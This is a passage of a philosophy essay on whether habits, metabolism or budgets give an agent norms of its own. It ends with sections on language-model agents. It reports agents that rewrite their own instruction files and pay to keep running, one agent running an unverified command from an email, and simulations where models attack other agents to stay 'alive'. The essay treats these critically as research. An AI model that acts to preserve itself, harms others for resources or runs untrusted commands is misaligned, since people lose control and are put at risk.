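The third requirement, *termination*, is that the behaviour must end in a way that reflects whether the agent has reached the goal. After a success, the agent moves on to something else. After a failure, it might adjust its method, try another, or turn to a different goal that makes sense in the circumstances. Repeating an action can be part of trying, as when someone knocks on a door three times to get an answer, but a broken washing machine that runs the same cycle all night is not trying to do anything. A robot that stops and records "failed" doesn't meet the requirement either, if nothing else in the robot changes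 as a result.

An agent needn't show all of this on every occasion. The guest who finds ginger ale in the fridge never goes to the café, but he was acting for a goal partly because he would have gone if the fridge had had none.

The infant meets these requirements fairly well. She sets off to get the toy. When experimenters moved the target while infants were on their way to it, the infants changed direction. If she fails, she may repeat the error, typically for five to seven trials, before she starts searching at B.

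The evidence comes from several kinds of experiment, and some of it is thin. Barandiaran and Rama found no study that put obstacles in an infant's way during the A-not-B task, so they rely on research about how infants cope with slopes and stairs. They also found surprisingly little published research on what infants do immediately after the wrong search, because experimenters usually start the next trial. That moment matters most for the third requirement, and it would be easy to film.

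Their claim that younger babies don't make the error because they can't get to either box also looks doubtful. Clearfield and colleagues found that young infants reach correctly in A-not-B tasks, so inability can't be the whole explanation. The theory fits better with the explanation that younger infants have not yet formed a strong enough habit of reaching to one place.

### Error as a failure of coordination

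Barandiaran and Rama locate the infant's error in the relation between her habit and her goal, even if each works as it usually does. The habit of going to A has succeeded by its own standard, since it has occurred again. But searching at A can serve her goal of getting the toy only if the toy is there, and she saw it hidden somewhere else.

They call this kind of dependence *dynamic presupposition*. When a man reaches for a fridge door, the movement of his arm presupposes that his leg will hold his weight. If the leg gives way, the reach fails, even if the arm moved as it should. On this account, an error is a lack of coordination among such movements, or between them and the goals they serve.

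However, a lack of coordination can't be sufficient for error. A heater set to 22 degrees and an air conditioner set to 18 will work against each other in the same room all day. Their owner has made a mistake, but it would be odd to say the machines had. Barandiaran and Rama can answer that the infant's activities, unlike those of the machines, belong to an organization that depends on them to continue.

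This answer needs care, because the infant's way of life will survive one lost toy. Barandiaran and Rama say only that unresolved tensions leave traces that could ultimately endanger an agent's identity, and a single failed search seems very unlikely to do that. Their discussion of the heart suggests a better answer. A heart that skips a beat has failed to do something the rest of the body relies on, although nobody dies of one skipped beat. Similarly, much else in the infant's life depends on looking for things where they went, so one search can go wrong by that standard without putting anything in danger.

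### Why one habit is not enough

Barandiaran and Rama accept that a single habit has a basic kind of norm, but they say the habit "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject."

The comparison with a parasite fits because a habit uses muscles, nerves and surroundings that it did not produce, and it can keep going whether or not this is good for the animal.

Barandiaran and Rama hold that an agent appears only when many habits depend on one another. Di Paolo and colleagues likewise describe agency as an organized network of *sensorimotor schemes*, units of coordinated sensing and moving such as grasping a cup or walking down a road. In a passage Barandiaran and Rama quote, *Sensorimotor Life* compares this network to a cell. The cell's chemistry determines which temperatures and concentrations of food it can survive. Similarly, the dependencies among schemes determine what the network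 needs to continue, so carrying out any one scheme can be good or bad for the whole network.

A woman who plays the violin in an amateur quartet can keep up at rehearsals because she practises. The rehearsals give her a reason to practise, and they are where she sees most of her friends. If she stops practising, she plays badly, finds the rehearsals embarrassing and begins to miss them. Then she sees less of her friends and has less reason to practise. This part of her life may end in this way while she remains in excellent health. Missing practice was bad for that part of her life, and we can explain why without mentioning her metabolism.

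Dependence among habits doesn't by itself solve the problem of the river, because a river's channels can depend on one another too. In a delta, a channel that deepens takes water from the others, which may then fill with silt. Yet it is hard to believe that a delta does well or badly.

Unlike the delta, the violinist can notice that rehearsals are going badly and respond by practising more, choosing easier music or telling the others that she needs a month off. Barandiaran and Rama quote a 2006 definition by Barandiaran and Moreno, who describe what is distinctive of cognition as the "adaptive preservation" of a web of such structures. The word "adaptive" adds something like the capacity that Thompson requires of a cell, but applies it to a way of behaving instead of a body. Di Paolo and colleagues also draw on Piaget's theory of *equilibration*, which concerns how children restore the fit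 between their actions and the world after something disturbs it.

The network version of the habit view is therefore much stronger than the single-habit version. It can exclude both the river and the delta, and it includes an account of what an agent is. But its requirements are also stricter, and most of the simulated habits in the previous section would not meet them.

### When a habit is bad for the body

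The network also helps explain what is wrong with a bad habit. If recurrence were the only standard, no habit that kept going could be bad. In *The Enactive Approach to Habits*, Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2019) see this as a possible weakness in the enactive account. They propose that a habit is bad if it is good for itself but significantly harms the person's well-being by overruling other habits that the situation calls for.

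Smoking often fits this definition. A man who leaves the table three times during dinner to smoke keeps up that habit by neglecting his habits as a host and a friend. But the definition seems to leave out part of what is bad about smoking. Suppose another man lives alone, smokes only on his balcony after work, and never misses anything else because of it. His lungs are slowly getting worse. Until he becomes too ill to do what he usually does, smoking overrides none of his other habits, yet it is already bad for him. The obvious explanation is that it damages his body, and that explanation relies on a metabolic standard.

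At least three standards can therefore apply to smoking a cigarette. It keeps the habit going, may disrupt the rest of the smoker's life, and harms his lungs. None of these standards can be derived from the others. The metabolic view does not easily explain the first two, and the habit view does not easily explain the third, which is a good reason to think that a living person is subject to both metabolic and habitual norms.

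Smoking is an imperfect example because nicotine changes the body that the habit depends on. A smoker who goes without it feels withdrawal, so part of the conflict is between one bodily condition and another. Baumeister (2017) nevertheless argues that smokers lose control over their desires but largely keep control over their actions. In his view, addictive smoking may resemble a habit that continues unless the smoker makes a specific effort to stop it. This fits the network account quite well, because if a smoker can resist a habit for the sake of his children or his running club, the habit isn't the whole of the agent.

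The conflict between habit and body is also unequal. If the smoker quits, his body goes on without the habit, but if smoking kills him, the habit ends too. Defenders of the metabolic view can fairly conclude that the smoker's habits can't exist without his metabolism, but this doesn't show that his metabolism determines what counts as success for those habits.

### Whether habits need a living body

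An infant and a smoker both have metabolisms, so we can't learn from either whether a network of habits could have norms without a metabolism. To see how far the habit view departs from the metabolic view, we need to separate three claims about habits and living bodies.

- The *factual claim* is that networks of habits have so far arisen only in living bodies.
- The *stakes claim* is that they can arise only there, because nothing is at stake in a habit unless it belongs to a body that can die.
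- The *medium claim* is that they need only some medium in which patterns fade and their own activity renews them. Nerve tissue would be one such medium, and a running program might be another.

The factual claim is compatible with either of the others, but the stakes claim and the medium claim contradict each other. In their writing, defenders of the habit view do not all go as far as the medium claim, and defenders of the metabolic view do not all go as far as the stakes claim.

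Barandiaran and Rama describe how habits arise in animals with nervous systems and muscles. They say the organization of behaviour is analogous to biological organization but distinct from it, and that it is supported by the body and contributes to it. This goes a little further than the factual claim because they say how the two are related in animals, but they don't say the relation must hold everywhere. They deny that a machine has purposes merely because its designer gave it a task. In their account of what would give an agent purposes of its own, they mention a precarious network of schemes but not metabolism. This is compatible with the medium claim, but they don't assert it. They also set aside the question of how biological norms carry over into behaviour, which is where an argument for the stakes claim would probably have to start.

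The chapter *Sensorimotor agency* in *Sensorimotor Life* argues that the agency involved in perception can't be based solely on an organism's biological well-being, because many activities of animals with rich sensorimotor lives serve other interests. It proposes that a network of precarious schemes that stabilize one another can satisfy the conditions for agency. The proposal doesn't add metabolism as a condition, so someone who accepts the medium claim can use it. But the argument is about animals, and the word "solely" leaves biological well-being some role. The chapter also treats agency at the level of the organism, of sensing and moving, and of social life as interdependent. None of this commits Di Paolo and his co-authors to a view on whether something non-living could be such an agent.

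Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese come closer to the stakes claim. They accept that habits are a central source of norms, but they trace an autonomous system's concern for its own conservation to its precarious metabolism and its potential to die. If all concern comes from these, a habit in software would involve no concern. However, they link concern to metabolism while explaining the basic ideas of enactivism, not in an argument about machines.

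Thompson does not limit closure to metabolism. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), he, Varela and Rosch attributed it to the nervous system and illustrated it with Bittorio, a cellular automaton whose ring of cells meets a random series of ones and zeros. With a suitable rule, only an odd sequence of encounters changes the ring's pattern in a lasting way. They wrote that Bittorio "brings forth a domain of significance" from its surroundings. But this significance is much less than a norm. No sequence can destroy the ring, so nothing is at stake for Bittorio, and odd sequences are significant only in that they change its pattern.

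Thompson's later work with Di Paolo adds the requirement of precariousness, which Bittorio doesn't meet, but their definition of autonomy still isn't restricted to metabolism. However, they describe the enactive view as holding that cognition depends *constitutively* on the living body, understood as an autonomous system, which means that the living body is part of what cognition is. This claim is stronger than the factual one and close to the stakes claim, although it concerns cognition in general rather than habits in particular.

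Thompson doesn't seem to rule out every artificial system either. In *Could all life be sentient* (2025), he mentions the idea that an artificial system could be equivalent to an organism at a sufficiently fine-grained level, but sets artificial sentience aside because his subject is whether all organisms are sentient. Sentience is different from having norms, so we can infer little from this about whether he would think a network of habits could have norms.

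The clearest support for the medium claim comes from robotics. Some researchers deliberately leave out metabolism and try to build robots whose sensing and moving form self-sustaining networks, which they expect to provide values and goals much as metabolism does in living things. In 2015 Miguel Aguilera, Barandiaran and colleagues simulated a robot that switched between approaching a blue light and a green one. Its controller had only three oscillators (units with rhythmic activity), but together they produced dozens of patterns. Each pattern tended to lead to certain others, so the researchers could draw them as a network. When they gave an identical robot a recording of the first robot's sensor readings, so that its movements no longer affected what it sensed, it produced different patterns and a differently shaped network.

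This is good evidence that a network of behaviour in software can depend on what the robot itself does. It is weaker evidence for the medium claim, because the comparison didn't test whether the network could fall apart or whether the robot would act to prevent that.

### What sets the standard and what makes it matter

These texts suggest that the habit view and the metabolic view are closer than their names imply. They clearly differ about what sets the standard. Nothing about an infant's metabolism makes A the wrong box, and the health of a violinist's cells doesn't determine whether she has practised enough. A defender of the metabolic view could accept this and still hold that these standards matter only because the infant and the violinist are living beings.

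That last step is harder to argue for. One possible argument is that habits fade because living tissue changes and needs upkeep. This is presumably true of animals, but the simulated robot's habits fade for a different reason, so the argument can't show that fading requires a body. A more promising argument is that a habit can matter only to someone, and that only a living thing can be someone. Jonas would have accepted this. But defenders of the network view think a network of habits can itself constitute an agent, so they will ask why the agent must also be alive. Repeating that it must would be no better than repeating premise 4 of the metabolic argument.

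The medium claim also has a gap, because every convincing example of a network that detects trouble and responds to it comes from an animal, and animals get hungry, tired and hurt. Barandiaran and Rama acknowledge that the body's condition can strongly influence how behaviour is organized. A network may need such pressures to hold together, and without them its habits might drift apart or settle into a single loop, as some of the simulated robots did. In that case, a non-living network might still be possible, but it would need a substitute for pressures such as hunger.

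## Language-model agents that must pay to keep running

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT takes in a text and calculates which words, or pieces of words, are likely to come next. It adds one of them to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer ends. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, that determine these calculations, and the weights don't change in ordinary use. In a conversation in The Transmitter (2025), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell said that such models aren't alive, can't die and have no goals. This is close to the metabolic view, but Barandiaran and Almendros, who hold the habit view, are also unwilling to call the model an agent.

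They test the model against the three conditions for agency from 2009. On individuality, they find it hard to say what the individual would be. It might be the text being processed, which differs in every conversation, the fixed series of operations, which the results don't change, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes. None of these keeps itself in existence by what it does. On normativity, they say the model operates without precariousness, since no answer, good or bad, affects whether it will still exist to give the next one. It fails the third condition, interactional asymmetry, only partly. The model waits for a prompt, but its own words become part of its next input, so it can steer its later output. Software that lets it keep notes, make plans and use tools strengthens this effect.

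Barandiaran and Almendros also point out that a model can often find a mistake in its earlier answer when asked, but never does so unprompted. This is weaker evidence that models lack norms of their own than the absence of precariousness is. Barandiaran and Almendros describe newer "reasoning" models with built-in planning and self-checking, and a model could be excellent at finding errors even if it had nothing to lose by making them.

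They accept norms above the metabolic scale, so they don't think ChatGPT's problem is its lack of a metabolism. Their verdict on ChatGPT therefore leaves open whether someone could build a different kind of system around a language model.

### Reward as a norm

One proposal is to look at how a system learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether such an agent evaluates its own behaviour and whether the standard it uses comes from the agent itself.

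Rafiee and Sutton answer no to both questions for supervised learning, where a system learns to match examples that people have labelled. A controller such as a thermostat, by contrast, registers how far it is from its target at each moment. A reinforcement learner can also take account of delayed effects, such as learning that giving up a queen was a good move because it led to a win twenty moves later. Rafiee and Sutton say that reinforcement learning makes evaluation part of the agent's activity, but they still answer no to the second question because the reward function comes from outside. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, so this criticism does not come from an opponent of the approach.

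It might help if the reward concerned the agent's own condition. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, describes agents with internal variables, such as energy or heat, that each have a preferred range. The reward then has two parts:

reward = task reward − λ × cost

The cost measures how far the variables have strayed from their ranges, and λ sets its weight. Suppose a designer wants a cleaning robot's battery to stay between 20 and 80 percent, counts one unit of cost for each percentage point outside that range, and sets λ to 0.5. At 10 percent, the robot loses 5 points. If it earns 8 points for picking up dirt, its net reward is still 3. Candia-Rivera suggests that a term like this may prevent success at the task from making up for serious internal instability, but if the weighted cost is simply subtracted from the task reward, a large enough reward will always make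 up for it.

Even with a better formula, the designer would still choose the range. If she changed it to 40 to 60 percent, a battery at 30 percent would count as a failure, although the battery hadn't changed. Froese and Ziemke made the same objection to limits on artificial neurons. Candia-Rivera doesn't claim otherwise, and says that artificial systems have no existential concern.

In reinforcement learning, behaviour that earns little reward becomes rarer during training and may vanish, so a pattern of behaviour can perish while the computer keeps working. This may interest proponents of the habit view because it resembles the fading of the simulated robot's habits. But the robot's fading rule favoured no pattern over another, and a habit lasted simply by recurring. A rewarded behaviour lasts because it scores well on a function that somebody wrote. If the programmer reversed the sign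 of that function, training would preserve the behaviour it now removes. The standard is therefore still an assigned norm, even though the agent applies it to itself.

### Six agents and a budget

Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goal. Unlike the model, Leonard also has a body to feed. OpenLife, a project by researchers in Tokyo, gives language models notes and replaces the need to eat with a need to pay to keep running.

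*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reports on about twelve weeks with six agents, called sami, liv, nyx, uro, me and ne. A timer starts each agent's session. The software loads files that describe who the agent is and how it should act, and the language model reads them and then acts, for example by writing an article, messaging another agent or looking for paid work. Other processes turn the session record into a lasting memory and suggest changes to the files. The model retains nothing when the session ends, which sami openlife describes in *Day 6* with the words "I die every 30 minutes." The next session starts from what the files contain.

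The agents can rewrite the files that describe them. One agent, sami (2026), reports in a post that its file originally described "an excellent assistant" and that it replaced this with its own text, which ends with a greeting to the next session. Masumori and colleagues call this a limited self-reconstructive loop, because in each session the agent edits the text that will shape the next one.

These agents have a budget instead of hunger. Every call to the language model costs money, which the software subtracts from the agent's balance, and the researchers treat an empty balance as "operational death". They say that this makes persistence normative, and they cite Di Paolo, Thompson and the 2009 definition of agency as background. They don't claim to have created life or to have achieved closure or self-production.

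The first crisis came early, when a timer woke an agent every five minutes all night, at a few cents each time. Waking the agent and putting it back to sleep used most of the day's money. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

### What the agents earned and how they changed

Each agent began with 600 dollars and was supposed to run until the money was gone. None earned enough by then to keep going. From 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of 15 dollars a day. In mid-June, on sami's 85th day, a stranger bought a book of its essays for 5 dollars, which would cover eight hours at that rate. Masumori and colleagues call the sale the first income an agent earned on its own, outside any assigned task.

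The agent's own accounts are slightly different. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife mentions 50 dollars for a bot it built for a client in its second week. Perhaps the researchers don't count this because they had some part in arranging the job. The spending figure looks more like a calculation than a record of actual charges, since it is exactly 79 times a daily budget of 30 dollars. But a post from Day 75 already gives the same total, and another post puts the daily budget at 15 dollars. On any of these figures, sami earned only a small fraction of what it cost.

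Masumori and colleagues partly blame the internet, where phone checks and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out programs) make it hard for an agent to open an account or get paid. They also found that a model that is competent at solving assigned problems is much weaker at finding problems whose solution would help it keep running. *E. coli*, by contrast, finds sugar without anyone setting it the task.

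The agents did become more active without prompting. The researchers sorted about 10,500 messages on Discord, the chat platform they shared with the agents. They counted a message as a reaction if someone else had posted in the previous fifteen minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. At first almost all were reactions, but by June most were spontaneous.

Spontaneous messages rose steeply after Masumori and colleagues rewrote the agents' standing instructions in late April, so the rise is weak evidence that the behaviour emerged by itself. The old instructions, which came with the platform, described each agent as a personal assistant and told it not to seek its own preservation. The new ones described it as a form of artificial life. A language model told that it is alive will probably write more like something alive, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from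 anything that emerged by itself. The measure is also generous, because it counts a message triggered by the agents' wake-up timer as spontaneous if nobody has posted recently.

### Whether an agent without money starves or freezes

Boden dismissed the energy level of a simulated animal because it was only a number, while the computer ran on electricity from the wall. OpenLife's budget is harder to dismiss because when sami's balance falls, somebody has paid for computation that sami's activity used up. In this respect the agent is more like the mechanical tortoises, which ran on their own batteries, than like a simulated animal. Whether it has anything at stake, though, depends on what happens when the money runs out.

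If sami's balance reaches zero, the software stops calling the language model. The file that describes sami stays on the disk, and so does its memory, which after ten weeks had 2,690 items connected by 10,210 links. The model keeps running on a company's servers for other customers. Sami's activity stops, but it also stops after every session. At the end of *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*, samiopenlife writes of its next session, "I will not remember writing this. The file will still be here." Under the allowance sami now receives, overspending stops it only until the budget resets at seven in the morning, as it explains in *What $15 a Day Buys You*.

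Starvation kills a person by damaging the body, whereas an agent that runs out of money stops undamaged. A person without food uses up the sugar stored in the liver within about a day, then lives mainly on fat, and eventually breaks down muscle, including heart muscle. An agent with one dollar left has the same files as it had with 600 dollars and works just as well.

The possibility of restarting an agent does not settle whether its budget can give it norms of its own, because Boden's frozen seeds and spores can restart too. The more relevant difference is in what happens during activity. An active bacterium falls apart without sugar, which is why it has to feed. The agent never deteriorates for lack of money while it is active, because it freezes when the money runs out.

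If the budget was meant to imitate metabolism, it also has the flaw of rewarding inactivity. If each waking costs five cents, 600 dollars pays for 12,000 wakings, enough for about six weeks at one every five minutes or nearly 33 years at one a day. The agents can change the interval, so an agent that cared only about avoiding operational death should do almost nothing, whereas a bacterium that does nothing dies unless it belongs to a species that can first form a spore.

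The other three questions have mixed answers. The record clearly shows that the agent's own earnings never renewed it. When the original money failed, the allowance took over, like the backup generator in the first section's diagram that starts when the ring stops, except that here the ring had never run by itself.

The conditions of "death" came partly from the researchers and partly from the market. Computation costs money, so the budget was less arbitrary than a timer that deletes a file. But the researchers decided that an empty balance would stop an agent, and on 9 May they replaced one rule about money with another without changing the agents' files. They could not have changed the point at which a bacterium starves by adopting a new rule. The agent nyx ran on a local model, so presumably nobody charged for its calls and its budget was only a convention.

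OpenLife does best on the last question, whether anything responds to the danger. Masumori and colleagues report that agents under budget pressure saved, waited and changed strategy. When mass posting brought little response, the agents moved to writing that only they could produce. This looks much more like the adaptivity Thompson requires than anything the flame, the glider or the simulated robot did. Nothing in the robot responded when one of its habits was about to perish. The OpenLife agents do respond to a danger, though it is hard to find anything that the danger would destroy.

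### Deletion and copying

A designer could make an agent harder to restart after it runs out of money. *I Helped Build an AI That Can Die* describes a trading agent whose software deletes its memory and the container it runs in when its balance reaches zero. If the deletion works and nobody has a backup, the agent can't be restarted unchanged.

This answers the complaint about pausing, but it makes the agent more like the self-deleting program from the section on habits, because the designer has added a danger without adding a need. If someone removed the delete instruction, the agent would trade exactly as before and running out of money would be harmless. Nobody can make starvation harmless to an active bacterium by removing one part and leaving the rest of its life unchanged, because the processes that sugar fuels hold the bacterium together.

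Copying an agent can also make it unclear whether it has died. Suppose the researchers copy sami's files to a second computer and run both versions. Both start from the same greeting, and after a few days they have different memories. Then the first one stops for good. Whether sami has died depends on what the name refers to. If it refers to the contents of the files, sami survives as long as a copy exists anywhere. If it refers to a single session, sami dies many times a day. If it refers to one particular chain of sessions, each starting from what the last one left behind, the first chain has ended and the second is something else with the same beginning.

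The third reading is the best one for a defender of software norms, because it makes the agent a particular process with a beginning and an end. Copying is then no more of an objection than cell division is. When a bacterium divides and one of the two cells starves, that cell dies even if the other has plenty of sugar.

But the chain depends very little on its own activity. If a session writes nothing down, the timer still starts the next one, which reads slightly older notes and carries on. The agent can end the chain through its own actions. For example, the agent liv once received an access key in an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it, and a worse command might have wiped its files. But precariousness requires that the chain would run down without the agent's activity, and a file that nobody touches stays as it is.

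### Attacks and poison on a simulated grid

Many people find the behaviour of such agents more convincing than any argument about files. In one simulation, agents killed one another for food. Masumori and colleagues cite this simulation as a sign that language models may already be disposed to maintain themselves.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, an older simulation. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still, and gained 50 from food. It could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The researchers gave the agents no goal of surviving but told them that an agent whose energy fell below zero would die and leave the world.

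In one experiment, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. They ran it with the ordinary instructions and again with an added sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. In another experiment, they told a single agent to fetch treasure from the north, either by a safe path or through poison that would soon kill it. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked in the first experiment and complied with the instruction in the second.

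| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" added | Complied, safe path | Complied, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 100 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 0 | 100 | 83.3 |

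Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude-3.5-Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 percent of the ordinary trials. All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, so there were probably six trials of each kind. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still turn up about 8 percent of the time.

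Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts. They think GPT-4o's attacks may be an example because they mostly stopped when the model treated the situation as a game. The result seems to be evidence against this. Both versions were simulations with the same rules and the same energy, and only the description changed. A person will also do things in a game that she wouldn't do otherwise, because she believes that nothing real is at stake. But if she is starving, she will go on starving even if she is told it's a game, and nothing in the simulation corresponds to this.

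The poison experiment also has a simpler explanation. If an agent expects the poison to kill it before it reaches the treasure, the task alone gives it a reason to avoid the poison, even if it doesn't value its life for any other purpose.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the behaviour comes from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. This is very plausible, since the instructions spoke of dying and asked the agents to describe their thoughts and feelings. The behaviour could still be genuine, since a bacterium inherited its receptors too. The test is whether the behaviour sustains the thing that produces it. An attack on the grid brings in energy, which keeps an agent in the simulation. But when an agent's energy reaches zero, the grid loses only an entry with an energy score and a memory of the last three steps. The language model that produced the attack is unaffected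 and goes on answering requests.

A better experiment would separate what agents are told about running out of energy from what actually happens. Some agents would read that they die at zero energy, although nothing happened to them there, and others would read that zero was harmless, although the program removed them. If only the first group avoided zero, we'd know that the agents were responding to what they had read. That wouldn't prove they had nothing at stake, because people also learn about many dangers from words. A patient who takes pills only because her doctor told her to still has something to lose. Behaviour can show what an agent responds to, but whether it has a stake depends on whether anything would perish.

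Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) ran a later simulation, reported in *The Energy Society*, in which five small language models spent energy on every token (roughly, a piece of a word) they produced. Each call used 0.015 × tokens × √size units, with size in billions of parameters, so a model with 4 billion parameters used 120 units to produce 4,000 tokens and a model with 9 billion used 180. The agents earned energy by answering exam questions. An agent shut down when its energy reached zero, but another could revive it by donating energy. A sentence in the instructions told the agents that staying active was their main motivation.

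When the instructions also told each agent to maximize its own energy, none of them donated any. When the instructions told them to maximize the group's total instead, one of the smaller agents spent 29 percent of its actions on donations, mostly to revive the two largest models, which used more energy than they earned. That smaller agent shut down in two of the five runs under the group instruction, but never under the individual one. Changing a sentence could turn its self-sacrifice on and off, which is not true of honeybees that die for their colony. Hansen and colleagues say they use the word "survival" only by analogy, and their results support that caution.

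### Battery, hardware or learned competence

Rafiee and Sutton end by asking what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and they mention battery state, hardware integrity and learned competence. OpenLife's budget is a kind of battery. The metabolic view mainly concerns the hardware, and the habit view something like learned competence, so it isn't surprising that the budget meets neither view's standard.

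On the metabolic view, an OpenLife agent has no norms of its own, because nothing it does rebuilds a body. The chips that run sami are in the same condition whether it earns 5 dollars or 5,000. On this view, the budget is a norm assigned to the agent, and it is a metabolism only metaphorically.

A defender of software norms can reply that this depends on the agent's failure to earn enough to keep running. If sami sold enough books to cover its costs, its activity would pay for the electricity it used and a share of the servers' upkeep. Unlike the glider, it would then be securing the energy it needed to continue. People also buy their food, and hardly anyone thinks this means their lives aren't at stake.

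People also have to digest the food they buy, which then becomes part of them. The agent's provider repairs its servers whether or not sami pays, because it has other customers. This seems a sufficient answer for current agents. The answer would be much weaker if an agent were a data centre's only customer and the machines would go unrepaired without its payments. Defenders of the metabolic view would then have to argue that paying for repairs is different from making them. They may be right, but they would need to explain why the difference matters so much.

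On the habit view, norms are more likely to be found in the agents' many activities that earned little or nothing than in the budget. Sami wrote essays, liv made animations, and uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music. If practices like these supported one another and faded when the agent neglected them, they might form a network with norms of its own. But the design of OpenLife's memory makes this less likely. The software sets the strength of the link between two items by having a language model rate how closely they are related in meaning, and it deliberately ignores how often they have occurred together. Unlike a habit in the simulated robot, which had to recur to last, a practice in OpenLife can last because a file describes it. Barandiaran and Almendros's complaint about the lack of precariousness therefore probably still applies.

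The best reply is that OpenLife's software doesn't only store memory. It also prunes and reweights it, and it revises the file on how to act only when a change recurs across several episodes. A pattern of conduct might therefore need repetition to become established, and might later be lost. The agents also became more distinct over time. Masumori and colleagues measured how easily the agents could be told apart by the content of what they wrote on their own. The score rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting level. The six agents ran on four different models, which might explain a constant difference but doesn't easily explain a growing one.

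However, growing memories full of different topics would explain it without any habit being at risk. A direct test would be to stop uro from composing for a month. If uro then resumed composing exactly as before, the practice was stored in its files. If it no longer composed, and its other activities had faltered too, the habit view would have its first good example in a language-model agent.

An OpenLife agent probably would lose things outside its files during a long pause, though. To prove that they were running on their own, the agents devised a system in which established agents sign a statement that they recognize another as the same continuing peer. If sami stopped for a year, its files would be intact, but its readers would have left, some of its accounts might have lapsed, and the other agents might no longer have any reason to vouch for it. Restoring the files wouldn't reverse these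 losses.

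## Exchanges that keep themselves going among AI agents

If sami were paused for a year, much of what it would lose would be in what its readers and the other agents do, not in its files. This suggests looking for software norms in the exchanges between agents rather than inside any one agent. A conversation, a shared word or a division of labour might last only because a group keeps it up, and might end even though every agent in the group still works as well as before. Enactive researchers first developed this idea for people.

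### Two people in a corridor

De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) argue in *Participatory Sense-Making* that an interaction can keep itself going. Their example is two people who meet in a narrow corridor. Each steps aside to let the other pass, but they choose the same side, then both correct themselves at the same moment and block each other again. Each matching sidestep leaves them face to face in a tight space, which makes another one likely. Neither person wants this, and it continues partly because both are trying to end it. It stops when one of them does something other than sidestep, such as waving the other through.

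De Jaegher and Di Paolo distinguish this from mere coordination, which is very common. Two pendulum clocks on the same wall can fall into step because each makes the wall vibrate slightly, but this doesn't keep the clocks on the wall. In the corridor, the coordination helps prolong the encounter, and the encounter makes more coordination likely. They therefore consider the interaction autonomous in the same sense as a cell, because it is closed and precarious, even if it lasts only a few seconds.

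If closure and precariousness are enough for norms, as Barandiaran and colleagues held in 2009, then the interaction between two walkers who keep blocking each other in a corridor succeeds as long as it continues and fails when somebody says "after you". This is hard to believe, for much the same reason as in the river example. De Jaegher and Di Paolo say that the sidesteps are functional for the interaction and not for the walkers' intentions, which is a weaker claim than saying that the interaction has something at stake.

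The blockage isn't a habit either, because a third collision today doesn't make one tomorrow more likely, and most people start to laugh and find another way past. Longer relationships are a better candidate for a habit. De Jaegher and Di Paolo expect that when an interaction breaks down and recovers, the people in it become slightly better able to continue or restart it.

### Finding a partner by touch

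In *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009) studied contact between people in the laboratory. Lenay and Stewart (2012) describe the design in detail in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*. Two blindfolded people sat in separate rooms, each with one hand on a computer mouse and a finger of the other hand on a pad of small pins. Each mouse moved a sensor, 4 pixels wide, along a shared line. The line was 600 pixels long, and its ends joined to make a circle. Whenever a person's sensor met an object, the pins under their finger rose in the same way, whatever the object was.

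Each person could meet three things on the line: the partner's sensor, a fixed lure, and a mobile lure that stayed 50 pixels from the partner's sensor and copied all its movements. When the two sensors met, both people felt the touch. When someone touched the mobile lure, the partner felt nothing and so could not respond. Ten pairs took part and were told to click the mouse whenever they thought they had met their partner.

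| Source of the touch | Share of touches (%) | Share of clicks (%) | Clicks relative to touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 52 | 66 | 1.26 |
| Mobile lure | 15 | 23 | 1.51 |
| Fixed lure | 33 | 11 | 0.33 |

About two thirds of the clicks followed a touch from the partner, so the pairs did well. But each touch from the partner was no more likely to lead to a click than a touch from the mobile lure (last column). People apparently couldn't tell the two apart, and clicked correctly mainly because they met their partner more than three times as often as the lure.

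Lenay and Stewart explain this by people's tendency to turn back when they feel a touch, to find its source. When two partners meet, both turn back, so their sensors keep crossing. When a person meets the mobile lure, only that person turns back, while the partner moves on and takes the lure along.

The mobile lure keeps the partner's movements but removes their response, so the experiment is a good test of whether the contact depends on both people. It is weaker evidence that an interaction can have a direction of its own, since the participants were trying to find each other. De Jaegher and Di Paolo mention an older experiment that comes closer to showing this, in which Schmidt and O'Brien asked pairs of people to swing pendulums without falling into step. The pairs managed it when they weren't looking at each other, but tended strongly to fall into step when they were.

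### Four tests for a collective habit

In a later version of the touch experiment, each of the three kinds of object made a different sound, and 20 people had to work out which sound belonged to which object. The share who identified all three correctly rose from 65 percent in the first of four sessions to 85 percent in the last. Some of the improvement probably came from getting used to the equipment, but people also carried something from one exchange into the next.

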